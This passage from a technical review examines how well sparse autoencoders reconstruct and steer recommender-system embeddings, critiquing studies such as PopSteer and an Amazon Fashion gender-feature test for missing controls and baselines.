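The matrix factorization row is the closest published test of the kind of model in dispute, and its results are good on three of the four datasets. The percentages for local businesses are imprecise because the original nDCG@10 was only 0.0036, so a change of 0.0001 moves them by almost three points.

On the music data, all four recommenders lost between a fifth and a quarter of their accuracy, so it is hard to accept Wang and colleagues' description of performance as largely stable on all four datasets. Since the recommenders are so different, the cause of the loss probably lies in the data.

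Wang and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder that compresses each vector into eight numbers, using the same eight dimensions for every user. An SAE with eight active features can choose a different eight out of 1,024 for each user. With matrix factorization, the ordinary autoencoder kept 82 per cent of nDCG@10 on films but only 18 per cent on music. The music listeners' vectors therefore seem to spread over many more directions than the film viewers' vectors, and eight features may be too few for them.

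The same comparison is some of the better evidence that these vectors have sparse structure. On the music data, the SAE kept more than four times as much as the ordinary autoencoder. The autoencoder would have done as well if a few broad directions held nearly everything that mattered, so different listeners must depend on different directions.

### When the code is longer than the embedding

Klenitskiy and colleagues varied the L1 penalty on an SAE with 2,048 features and measured the effect on a film recommender with 64-dimensional hidden vectors. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in recommendations.

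| Average number of active features | Variance explained | nDCG@10 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.100 | 0.217 |
| 102 | 0.958 | 0.098 | 0.210 |
| 29 | 0.850 | 0.095 | 0.190 |
| 9 | 0.676 | 0.087 | 0.161 |
| 3 | 0.337 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.039 | 0.103 |

In the last row, the SAE explained almost none of the variance, yet the recommender still had an nDCG of 0.039 and a tenth of the catalogue still appeared in somebody's recommendations. Some information about users must have survived that explained variance doesn't measure. Nine features kept 87 per cent of the accuracy when measured from zero, but only 79 per cent of the accuracy above 0.039, which is the part the vectors add.

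Coverage fell faster than accuracy. With nine active features, nDCG was 13 per cent lower than in the original model and coverage was 26 per cent lower. The films that disappeared from everyone's recommendations were probably obscure, and obscure films contribute little to average accuracy. In the simulations with known features, SAEs also found the common features and missed the rare ones. A small loss in nDCG is therefore not enough to show an auditor that the decomposition preserves recommendations for niche audiences.

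For their main experiments, Klenitskiy and colleagues chose the setting with 102 active features, which is more than the 64 numbers those features replace. Accurate reconstruction at this setting is not evidence of hidden structure, because a trivial dictionary of 128 features can rebuild every 64-dimensional vector perfectly. It has one feature for the positive half of each dimension and one for the negative half, so at most 64 are active at once. These features reveal nothing because they are just the original dimensions split by sign.

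The case for the 102-feature code has to rest on readability. Its best features matched genres much better than the best dimensions did, so a person would understand some of the entries. A person could also read only the ten strongest features, but the accuracy of 0.098 was measured with all 102, so the accuracy of those ten alone would have to be measured separately.

A stronger penalty gives shorter codes but reduces accuracy, and it can reduce readability too. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that the mean correlation with genres fell both when they raised the penalty far above their chosen setting and when they lowered it until reconstruction was nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues found that allowing more active features usually improved reconstruction but left fewer features whose descriptions passed their prediction test. In two cases, however, the number that passed was highest at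 eight active features. The two teams used different measures and types of SAE, so their results don't settle how many active features are best, but neither team found that the code with the best reconstruction was the most readable.

### Sparse from the start

Some of the lost accuracy could come from sparsity itself. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (Vančura, Spišák and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check by comparing an SAE applied to ELSA's finished item embeddings with a version of ELSA that learns sparse item embeddings during training. This version starts with 4,096 dimensions and keeps only the largest numbers in each item's embedding, keeping fewer as training goes on. The table gives nDCG@100.

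| Data | Original ELSA | SAE, 128 active | SAE, 8 active | Trained sparse, 128 active | Trained sparse, 8 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.489 | 0.436 | 0.408 | 0.491 | 0.469 |
| MovieLens films | 0.429 | 0.391 | 0.353 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Netflix films | 0.395 | 0.341 | 0.314 | 0.393 | 0.357 |

With 128 non-zero numbers per item, the model trained to be sparse was as accurate as the original, while the SAE lost 9 to 14 per cent of the accuracy. Sparse codes can therefore hold nearly all the information this recommender needs. The loss comes from converting finished dense embeddings into sparse ones, and the claim that embeddings can be made readable after training depends on that step. This result supports the view that recommenders have to be built to be readable from the start.

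This result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, though. The SAE had only 10,000 to 21,000 item embeddings to learn from, compared with 128,621 user embeddings in Spišák and colleagues' film experiment. ELSA also uses item embeddings both to build the user's embedding and to score the candidates, so reconstruction errors affect both steps. In the film experiment, the SAE reconstructed only the user's embedding.

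*The Future is Sparse* (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025) introduced the SAE to save memory rather than to be readable. The fast method of comparing two items with it takes the dot product of their sparse codes, which ignores the overlap between different features. A slower method accounts for this overlap and is more accurate. If the numbers in the table come from the fast method, part of the loss is due to the comparison and not to the features.

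Kasalický and colleagues also tested their SAE on real users, with about 8.5 million people in each group. Replacing 768-dimensional embeddings with codes of 32 active features lowered the click-through rate by 1.35 per cent. Those embeddings came from a text model, so the result doesn't apply directly to collaborative filtering, but it suggests that people may hardly notice a modest loss of fidelity.

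### Training the SAE to imitate the scores

An SAE can also be trained to reproduce the recommender's output directly, using the prediction loss that Arviv and colleagues introduced. They varied the weight of this loss on the MovieLens data and compared each user's original top 30 recommendations with the top 30 from rebuilt embeddings, for both matrix factorization and their neural recommender.

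Without the prediction loss, rank-biased overlap and Kendall's tau were both poor. Both improved as the weight on that loss rose, but the gains tapered off at high weights while the codes became less sparse. The monosemanticity score was highest at intermediate weights. Some of this trade-off would occur whatever the prediction loss measured, because raising one term's weight while the sparsity penalties stay the same makes sparsity count for less in the total loss.

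A sceptic might ask whether an SAE trained to imitate outputs still describes the embeddings at all. A model could learn to copy a recommender's behaviour by a completely different route, and reading its features would then reveal nothing about the original. For matrix factorization with fixed user embeddings, the algebra rules this out. If e is the error in an item's rebuilt embedding, the average squared error in its scores over all users is

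eᵀMe

where M is the average of uuᵀ over the users, with each u written as a column. This is the ordinary squared error with a weight on each direction, and the weights depend on how strongly users' embeddings vary along it. Suppose that in two dimensions the users' first numbers have an average square of 4, their second numbers have an average square of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. An error of 0.1 in an item's first number then costs 0.04, and the same error in its second number costs only 0.0001. The SAE can neglect the second dimension, but so does the recommender.

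As long as the user embeddings don't all lie in a smaller subspace, the error in the scores is zero only if the rebuilt embedding is exactly right. An SAE trained to reduce this error therefore still describes the embeddings, but it gives most weight to the parts that affect recommendations. This makes it better for explaining recommendations than an SAE trained on squared error in the embeddings.

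The guarantee no longer holds when the SAE rebuilds both users and items, as Arviv and colleagues' does. If it turned the user (2, 0) into (1, 0) and the item (1, 0) into (2, 0), the score would still be 2 although both embeddings were wrong. It could also change all the embeddings without changing any score, by rotating the whole space or by stretching the user embeddings and shrinking the item embeddings to match. With a neural scoring function, even more pairs of embeddings can produce the same score. Arviv and colleagues include the squared error of the embeddings in their loss, which keeps the rebuilt embeddings close to the originals, though less so if the prediction loss has too much weight.

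### The missing row in the fashion study

Alfasi and colleagues tested their rebuilt item embeddings on held-out purchases while keeping the original user embeddings. They report results for their Matryoshka SAE and for a plain SAE of the same size.

| Measure | Plain SAE | Matryoshka SAE | Original recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.7685 | 0.7754 | Not reported |
| Recall@10 | 0.0057 | 0.0059 | Not reported |
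| nDCG@10 | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | Not reported |

AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen purchase above a randomly chosen non-purchase, so guessing gives 0.5. The Matryoshka SAE does slightly better than the plain SAE on every measure, which supports the claim that the nested training objective does no harm. But the differences are small and come from a single training run of each.

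We can't tell how much either SAE lost without figures for the original embeddings. The Matryoshka SAE kept nearly everything if the original AUC was 0.78, but lost about a third of the model's advantage over guessing if it was 0.90. The recall figures are low in absolute terms, but if the model ranked the full catalogue of 182,207 products, the SAEs found about a hundred times as many of the held-back purchases as a random list would, which is about 0.00005 of them. The rebuilt embeddings clearly keep something useful, but it may not be individual tastes, since a list of bestsellers would also beat random guessing.

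The list comparison also leaves out the original recommender's lists. For 20 sampled users, the top-ten lists from the two SAEs shared 87.5 per cent of their products, and the shared products differed in rank by 1.82 places on average. Alfasi and colleagues infer that the Matryoshka objective does not strongly alter the ranking behaviour of the underlying matrix factorization. But two SAEs trained on the same embeddings can agree because both have lost the same information. If both had kept popularity and little else, their lists would overlap almost completely and still differ greatly from the original recommendations.

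A good result for the original comparison would also need careful interpretation, because the SAE has 50 features for 20 dimensions and would need only 40 to copy them. High fidelity would be impressive if four features were active for a typical product, but unremarkable if 20 or more were. Alfasi and colleagues don't report this number.

The missing figures are easy to obtain because the original embeddings exist. Researchers could run the same evaluation on them, compare their top-ten recommendations with those from the rebuilt embeddings, and report the number of active features with the results.

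### What the remainder might contain

Part of what an SAE fails to reconstruct is probably noise, such as the random effects of training on the embedding of a product with only two buyers, and losing it leaves out nothing worth explaining. Another part is error that the SAE itself introduces, such as the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty. But the remainder may also include tastes too rare to get their own feature, or gradual scales, such as the one from lowbrow to serious films, which a sparse code represents poorly.

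The studies that measured reconstruction do not distinguish between these possibilities, but the same tools could be used to do so. One could train a linear probe on the remainders alone and check whether it still predicts genres or product categories. If it could identify women's clothing from the remainders of the fashion embeddings, that would show that the features for women's products had captured only part of that concept.

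Every fidelity figure here measures the whole dictionary, including the features nobody can read, so even perfect reconstruction would leave some of the recommender unexplained. Wang and colleagues' matrix factorization for groceries kept 96 per cent of its nDCG@10 with eight active SAE features per user. Only about one in nine of the SAE's features had passed the prediction test. If those features are active as often as the others, a shopper's eight would include fewer than one of them on average. Switching off every feature that failed the test and recomputing the recommendations would show how much of the 96 per cent comes from the readable features.

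## Whether changing a feature changes the recommendations

A match between a feature and a genre is only a correlation. The recommender might compute its scores from something else in the embedding that tends to accompany the genre. Researchers therefore use steering, which means editing a feature's value and checking how the recommendations change. If the recommender uses a science fiction feature, raising its value should produce more science fiction recommendations, lowering it should produce fewer, and little else should change.

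None of the steering experiments so far showed the altered lists to real users. The experiments can measure how editing a feature changes the recommendations, but not whether users like the new lists.

### An intervention step by step

Klenitskiy and colleagues encode a vector with the SAE, set one feature to a chosen value, decode the altered code, and replace the original vector in the recommender with the result. The recommender then computes its scores as usual.

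A user at (2, 0) likes the comedy A at (1, 0) and has no interest in the western B at (0, 1). The SAE has the three directions from the earlier worked example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with no bias. The user's raw scores are 2, −1 and −1, and negative scores become zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0). Item B activates only the second feature, so we can label that feature "western". If we set it to 3, the code becomes (2, 3, 0), which decodes to 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 2.61). A now scores 0.5 and B scores 2.61, so the system recommends the western.

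The comedy's score fell from 2 to 0.5 even though the comedy feature kept its value, because the two directions partly oppose each other. In general, if an intervention adds δ to a feature with direction d, the new score for a user u and an item x is

u·x + δ(d·x)

The second term is the same for every user. As δ grows, it outweighs the first, and every user gets the same list: the items furthest along d.

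When a recommender scores by dot product, this formula also means that pushing a user along almost any feature will steadily raise or lower a genre's average score, whether or not the feature has anything to do with that genre. Let g be the average embedding of all westerns minus the average embedding of everything else. Pushing a user by δ along d changes the average score of westerns, relative to other items, by δ(d·g). This is positive for every direction less than a right angle from g, which is half of all directions. A random direction in 20 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.18 with g, positive or negative, so it moves westerns about 18 per cent as much as the best direction would. In 64 dimensions the figure is about 10 per cent. Evidence that a feature represents westerns therefore has to come from the size of the effect and from what else changes.

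Researchers should compare the steered list with the list from the unedited reconstruction, because reconstruction alone changes some recommendations.

### Turning genres up and down

Klenitskiy and colleagues set the feature that best matched each of five film genres to every whole number from −10 to 10 at the last step of a viewer's history. They recorded the average share of each genre in the top ten recommendations. For all five features, the share of the matching genre rose steadily with the feature's value, from close to zero at large negative values to very high levels at large positive ones.

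One viewer's original list was mostly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction feature to 2 added several science fiction films, and setting it to 5 made the whole list science fiction, with action and thriller still among the most common genres. Another viewer's original list was all science fiction. Setting the feature to 0 removed some of these films, and setting it to −2 removed all of them.

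Setting an active feature to 0 switches it off, which shows what it was contributing. A value of −2 never occurs in normal use because the encoder can't output negative numbers, and a value of 5 is higher than almost anything in the data. Results at −2 and 5 therefore show how far someone can push the recommender, not how it normally works.

A random direction is unlikely to produce effects this strong. A big enough push along one would also fill the list with the films furthest in that direction, but those films would rarely all belong to one genre. The intervention also comes after the first of three transformer blocks, so the other two process the change before the model computes any scores. The simple formula above therefore doesn't guarantee a steady rise, and the result is evidence about how this network works.

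The side effects were mostly sensible. Raising the fantasy feature also brought in adventure films, while raising the children's feature reduced drama, thrillers and crime. On the music data, raising the rap feature increased hip-hop, and raising the metal feature increased rock. Steering can also show that a feature is mislabeled, as when steering BERT4Rec's supposed western feature brought in war films.

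Accuracy fell as the changes grew. For values between −2 and 2, nDCG@10 and catalogue coverage fell by less than 10 per cent in most cases, and users' lists differed from one another about as much as before. For values below −5 or above 5, the losses could be large. Strong suppression did as much damage as strong promotion, because removing one genre fills the list with genres unlike it.

### Steering with a supervised probe

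Klenitskiy and colleagues also steered with the linear probes they had trained on genre labels. They scaled the probe and SAE directions to be comparable and added them to the recommender's vectors. The two methods had very similar effects on science fiction, action and fantasy. The probe worked better for children's films, and the SAE feature worked better for westerns, a rare genre.

This is a good result for the SAE, since the probes were much better at detecting genres. But promoting a genre is a different task from detecting it. In a dot-product model, among pushes of equal length, the one along g, the difference between the averages, raises a genre's average score the most. A classifier gives less weight to dimensions on which films also vary for other reasons, even if the genre differs there, so its direction can be poor for steering. Although the SAE feature tied with the probe, it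 may still be worse than the best direction the labels could provide.

The SAE also needed the labels, but only to choose which of its 2,048 features to use. The best of 2,048 random directions in 64 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.4 with g, which is enough for considerable steering. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared the SAE only with the probe. An informative control would steer with the best direction for each genre from a random dictionary of the same size.

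### How much else moves

Wang and colleagues measured side effects across all the described features of SASRec. In cases where a feature was active, they multiplied its value by −10 or 10 and counted how often the top ten recommendations included an item that fitted the feature's description. They also counted how often the top ten included items that fitted the descriptions of other features.

| Data | Own concept, ×(−10) | Own concept, unchanged | Own concept, ×10 | Other concepts, all three settings |
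|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 6.7–7.2% |
| Films | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% | 2.4–2.9% |
| Music | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% | 4.0–4.3% |

The features affect their own concepts far more than the average other concept. But that average can hide large changes, because it covers hundreds of concepts, most of them unrelated to the feature, and a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. Boosting a feature for *Star Trek* could double the number of space films and halve the number of romances without moving the average much. The percentages also start low, so the drop from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent on the film data is a loss of about a sixth. A list of the five concepts that changed most for each feature would show more about specificity than the average does.

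Multiplying by −10 is also much more drastic than switching a feature off. Wang and colleagues included a multiplier of 0 in their individual examples but not in these averages, so we can't tell from the table how much the features contribute at their normal values.

### Blending a concept into a user's tastes

Spišák and colleagues use a gentler method. They rescale a user's code so that its values add up to 1, then mix in the chosen feature j:

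new code = (1 − α) × old code + α × (1 for feature j, 0 for all others)

If a user has three active features with values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an α of 0.1 scales them to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18 and sets the new feature to 0.1. The existing features keep their proportions and still make up 90 per cent of the code.

One user who had watched 33 films was recommended mainly classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir. With an α of 0.15, boosting the feature for the tag "Children" added *Toy Story*, and boosting the feature for "David Lynch" added *Mulholland Drive*. Boosting the feature for "Love story" added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suit someone who likes old films and musicals.

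Spišák and colleagues tested the method on many users by holding back some films from each user's history and steering towards the tag that most distinguished those films from the ones given to the recommender. This simulates a user who knows what kind of film they want. For ELSA, the recommender that depends only on the direction of a user's embedding, an α of 0.1 brought the recommendations closer to the target tag while keeping them relevant. But the target tag came from the same held-back films that were used to measure relevance, so the experiment doesn't show that steering improves recommendations when those films are unknown.

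The choice of feature mattered too. Spišák and colleagues compared the feature that most strongly represents a tag with the one whose activation is most distinctive to it. In ELSA, the representative feature worked better because the distinctive one promoted only some of the films with the tag. In MultVAE, the variational recommender, boosting representative features failed completely. Many tags shared a representative feature, so boosting it could not steer recommendations towards any one of them. Distinctive features worked better, but still not as well as in ELSA.

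Part of the difficulty may come from the rescaling, because forcing the code to add up to 1 changes the length of the rebuilt embedding, and MultVAE is sensitive to length. Whatever the cause, even features as selective for viewers' tags as MultVAE's can be poor at controlling recommendations.

### Promoting Bob Dylan to metal fans

One can also edit an item instead of a user. In a matrix factorization model trained on Last.fm listening data, Arviv and colleagues gradually raised the value of a genre feature in the code for Bob Dylan. He climbed into the top 30 recommendations of people who mainly listen to metal, contemporary pop or electronic music and had shown no interest in him. They also report steering users under eighteen towards children's films, suppressing horror for sensitive users, and promoting the film *Speed* to audiences with unrelated tastes.

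Editing an item uses the same arithmetic as editing a user. Adding δ times the direction d to an item's embedding changes its score for a user u by δ(u·d), so the item rises for everyone whose embedding points along d. Any direction would promote Dylan to some group of listeners. The feature adds a readable name for that group, and the experiment supports the name only if Dylan rises for metal fans and mostly doesn't for other listeners. Arviv and colleagues don't report how Dylan's rank changed among other listeners, or what happened when they raised an unrelated feature by the same amount.

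Dylan's higher rank also doesn't suggest that metal fans would enjoy him. The intervention makes the system treat him as if metal fans had been listening to him, which the data contradict. An unscrupulous platform could use the same kind of edit to promote items for money.

### Popularity features

The most careful steering experiments concern popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to show popular items more than their popularity warrants. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) introduced PopSteer, a method for finding the features responsible and adjusting them without retraining the recommender.

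PopSteer begins with artificial users, half of whom have consumed only popular items and half only unpopular ones. For each feature, it calculates Cohen's d, the difference between the feature's average values in the two groups divided by their typical spread. A feature that averages 1.2 for the popular group and 0.6 for the unpopular group, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both, has a Cohen's d of 1.5. PopSteer then lowers features with a positive d and raises those with a negative d, making larger adjustments when d is further from zero.

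Ahmadov and Mansoury tested this on SASRec with film ratings from MovieLens 1M and listening data from Last.fm. They measured unequal exposure with the Gini index, which is 0 when the system recommends every item equally often. Adjusting all 4,096 features lowered it from 0.749 to 0.668 on the film data and from 0.586 to 0.483 on the music data. Accuracy (nDCG@10) fell by about 5 per cent and 3 per cent respectively. PopSteer generally balanced accuracy and equal exposure better than four existing methods for reducing popularity bias and a random reshuffling of longer lists, although one of those methods, FA*IR, sometimes recommended slightly more of the unpopular music.

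They also added random noise to the features as a control. They report that PopSteer was consistently fairer, but with only the 1,024 most lopsided features adjusted, noise gave a lower (fairer) Gini index on the film data, 0.739 compared with 0.747 for PopSteer. The noise did reduce accuracy, whereas PopSteer did not. PopSteer was clearly fairer than noise only when it adjusted 3,072 features or more.

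Adjusting every feature is hardly a targeted intervention. Each feature changes by the same amount for every user, so if the change comes after the step that makes the code sparse, decoding adds the same vector to every user's embedding. Subtracting the average embedding of the artificial users who like popular items from that of the artificial users who like unpopular ones could give a similar vector without an SAE. Neither PopSteer study includes this simpler method as a baseline.

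Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, adjusted only features whose Cohen's d exceeded a threshold, and did so before the sparse step. They again used SASRec, with film ratings, beer reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. PopSteer gave a better trade-off between accuracy and even exposure than all six baselines on films and beer. On Yelp, two baselines spread exposure more evenly but lost more accuracy. PopSteer did best there when accuracy losses were small, and it improved SASRec's accuracy on that dataset by about 2.5 per cent.

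This study includes a control that the others lack. Ahmadov and Mansoury applied adjustments of the same sizes and signs to randomly chosen features, and they also added noise to the features PopSteer had selected. They tuned the settings so that accuracy fell by no more than 10 per cent. The table shows the share of catalogue items that were recommended at least five times.

| Data | Minimum Cohen's d | PopSteer | Random features | Noise |
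|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.5 | 57.1% | 47.5% | 47.3% |
| Beer | 0.5 | 30.0% | 24.3% | 22.7% |
| Yelp | 0.5 | 35.8% | 33.8% | 33.9% |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 34.1% | 34.5% | 33.8% |

Choosing the right features made a substantial difference for films and beer but a small one on Yelp, where random features did slightly better than PopSteer on both coverage and the Gini index at the strictest threshold. Ahmadov and Mansoury's statement that PopSteer was superior across all datasets is therefore a little too strong.

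Two other checks support this interpretation. First, the real users who most strongly activated the leading popularity feature had consumed an unusually large share of popular items, so the labels carried over from artificial users to real ones. Second, lowering the popularity features made exposure more equal, while lowering the features for unpopular items made it less equal. If steering worked only by disturbing the recommender, we would expect both changes to shift exposure in the same direction.

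These experiments are good evidence that SASRec's user embeddings contain popularity information, that this information affects its recommendations, and that SAE features can be used to control it. They don't show that popularity has its own feature, because PopSteer adjusts many features together and popularity may be spread across all of them.

### The Amazon Fashion gender test

Alfasi and colleagues changed the six features that a language model had associated with women's products. For a sample of 50 users, they multiplied these features by 1.5 or 0.5 and compared the top 50 recommendations before and after.

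| Setting | Women's products | Men's products | Overlap with original list | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 54% | 30% | 0.97 | 1.1 places |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 52% | 32% | 0.97 | 1.2 places |

Multiplying the features by numbers from 2 to 16 continued to raise the share of women's products gradually. Halving the features made bras, lingerie and flats less common and jeans and athletic wear more common.

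Alfasi and colleagues conclude that the six features form a controllable axis and are "not mere statistical artifacts". They consider the small changes an advantage, because they show that one can adjust the ranking without disrupting the rest of the recommendations. They call the experiment a causal validation of the features, and their claim that the opacity of embeddings is not fundamental depends largely on it.

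The effect was small. The 50 lists contain 2,500 recommendations, so one percentage point is 25 products, or one extra women's product for every two users. An overlap of 0.97 means about 75 of the 2,500 recommendations changed. If women's products gained 25 places out of 75, the changes leaned the predicted way. But the percentages are rounded, so the true gain could be anything from almost none to almost 50. Alfasi and colleagues give no margin of error, and the 75 changes aren't independent, because the same few products may have entered or left many lists.

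More importantly, the experiment didn't include a comparison in which six randomly chosen features were scaled. In a matrix factorization, changing almost any feature changes the average score of women's products, and moving the embedding in half of all directions raises it. The opposite effects of the two multipliers aren't two separate successes either, because the scores are linear in the embedding. If raising a set of features favours women's products, lowering the same features will almost always do the reverse. The gradual rise up to a multiplier of 16 follows from the same arithmetic, since the six features make up more of the embedding as the multiplier grows.

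The strongest products for the six features, which weren't chosen at random, were women's clothing and accessories. The features' directions therefore presumably point towards such products, and moving users along them should raise those products' scores. If the labels are right, the result is almost guaranteed. The experiment confirms that the directions roughly match the labels, which the lists of products had already indicated, but it adds little about how the recommender makes its decisions. The drop in bras and lingerie is more informative than the overall percentages because it is more specific, although it also lacks a comparison with other features.

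Alfasi and colleagues also leave it unclear what they scaled. They trained the SAE only on item embeddings, but they describe the intervention as scaling features in each user's representation. If they passed user embeddings through this SAE, they used it on inputs it was not trained to reconstruct. Its thresholds were fitted to items, and a feature that activates on dresses may not have a comparable meaning for users. If they scaled the item codes instead, the intervention changed the item representations and not the user representations, which is a different experiment from the one they describe. Arviv and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by training one SAE on both user and item embeddings.

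Scaling six random features in the same way for the same 50 users, and repeating this with a few hundred random sets, would show whether a shift of one point is unusual. This requires no new training. If nearly all the random sets moved the share of women's products by much less than a point, that would be good evidence that the gender features affect this share more than arbitrary features do.

### What steering can and cannot show

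For matrix factorization, one can find out how much a feature contributes without steering at all. If an item's code has the values f₁, f₂ and so on, its score for a user u is

u·x = f₁(u·d₁) + f₂(u·d₂) + … + u·c + u·e

where c is the decoder's fixed offset and e is the part of the embedding that the SAE failed to rebuild. Each term is the exact contribution of one feature. In the earlier example, the item at (0.9, 0.1) had the code (0.7, 0, 0), so for the user (2, 0) its first feature supplied 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 of the score of 1.8. Switching that feature off would lower the score by exactly 1.4. An auditor could use this formula to report how much of each recommendation in the fashion data comes from the six gender features.

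However, the formula holds for any dictionary, including one with random directions, so a feature's contribution to scores can't show that it is the right unit for describing the recommender. Steering has the same limit in a dot-product model, because every direction along which items differ affects the scores.

Steering can also give a feature an influence it never normally has. Item C at (1, 5) scores 2 for the user (2, 0), the same as A. If somebody moves this user to (2, 1), C's score rises to 7 while A's stays at 2. The second dimension, which previously had no effect on this user's recommendations, now dominates them. If every real user's second number were 0, steering along that dimension would strongly change the recommendations without explaining anything about the recommender's actual behaviour. To explain existing recommendations, researchers have to switch off features that are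 already active and see which items drop out.

To show that SAE features are better units than other directions, an experiment should compare them with random features changed by the same amount, the recommender's original dimensions, the best match from a random dictionary, and g, the difference between a genre's average embedding and that of everything else. The comparison would also be fairer if every direction had the same effect on the target genre. For example, one could move embeddings along each direction until half the list is science fiction, then measure how much accuracy, coverage and the mix of other genres have changed. A direction that reached the target with fewer unwanted changes would be a better way to control the concept.

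The most convincing evidence would be a correct prediction about something that played no part in choosing or naming the feature. The prediction would have to cover more than the items that activate the feature, because in a dot-product model steering promotes nearly the same items. A survey that records who has recently had a child, like the one Kozaczuk and colleagues used, could test such a prediction. Suppose an SAE finds a feature that looks like "new parent", and a researcher switches it off for every user of a recommender trained only on purchases. If the label is right, the recommendations should become less accurate mainly for people who reported a new child, and mainly for the things they went on to buy for the child. If accuracy fell equally for everyone, the feature would represent something broader than new parenthood.
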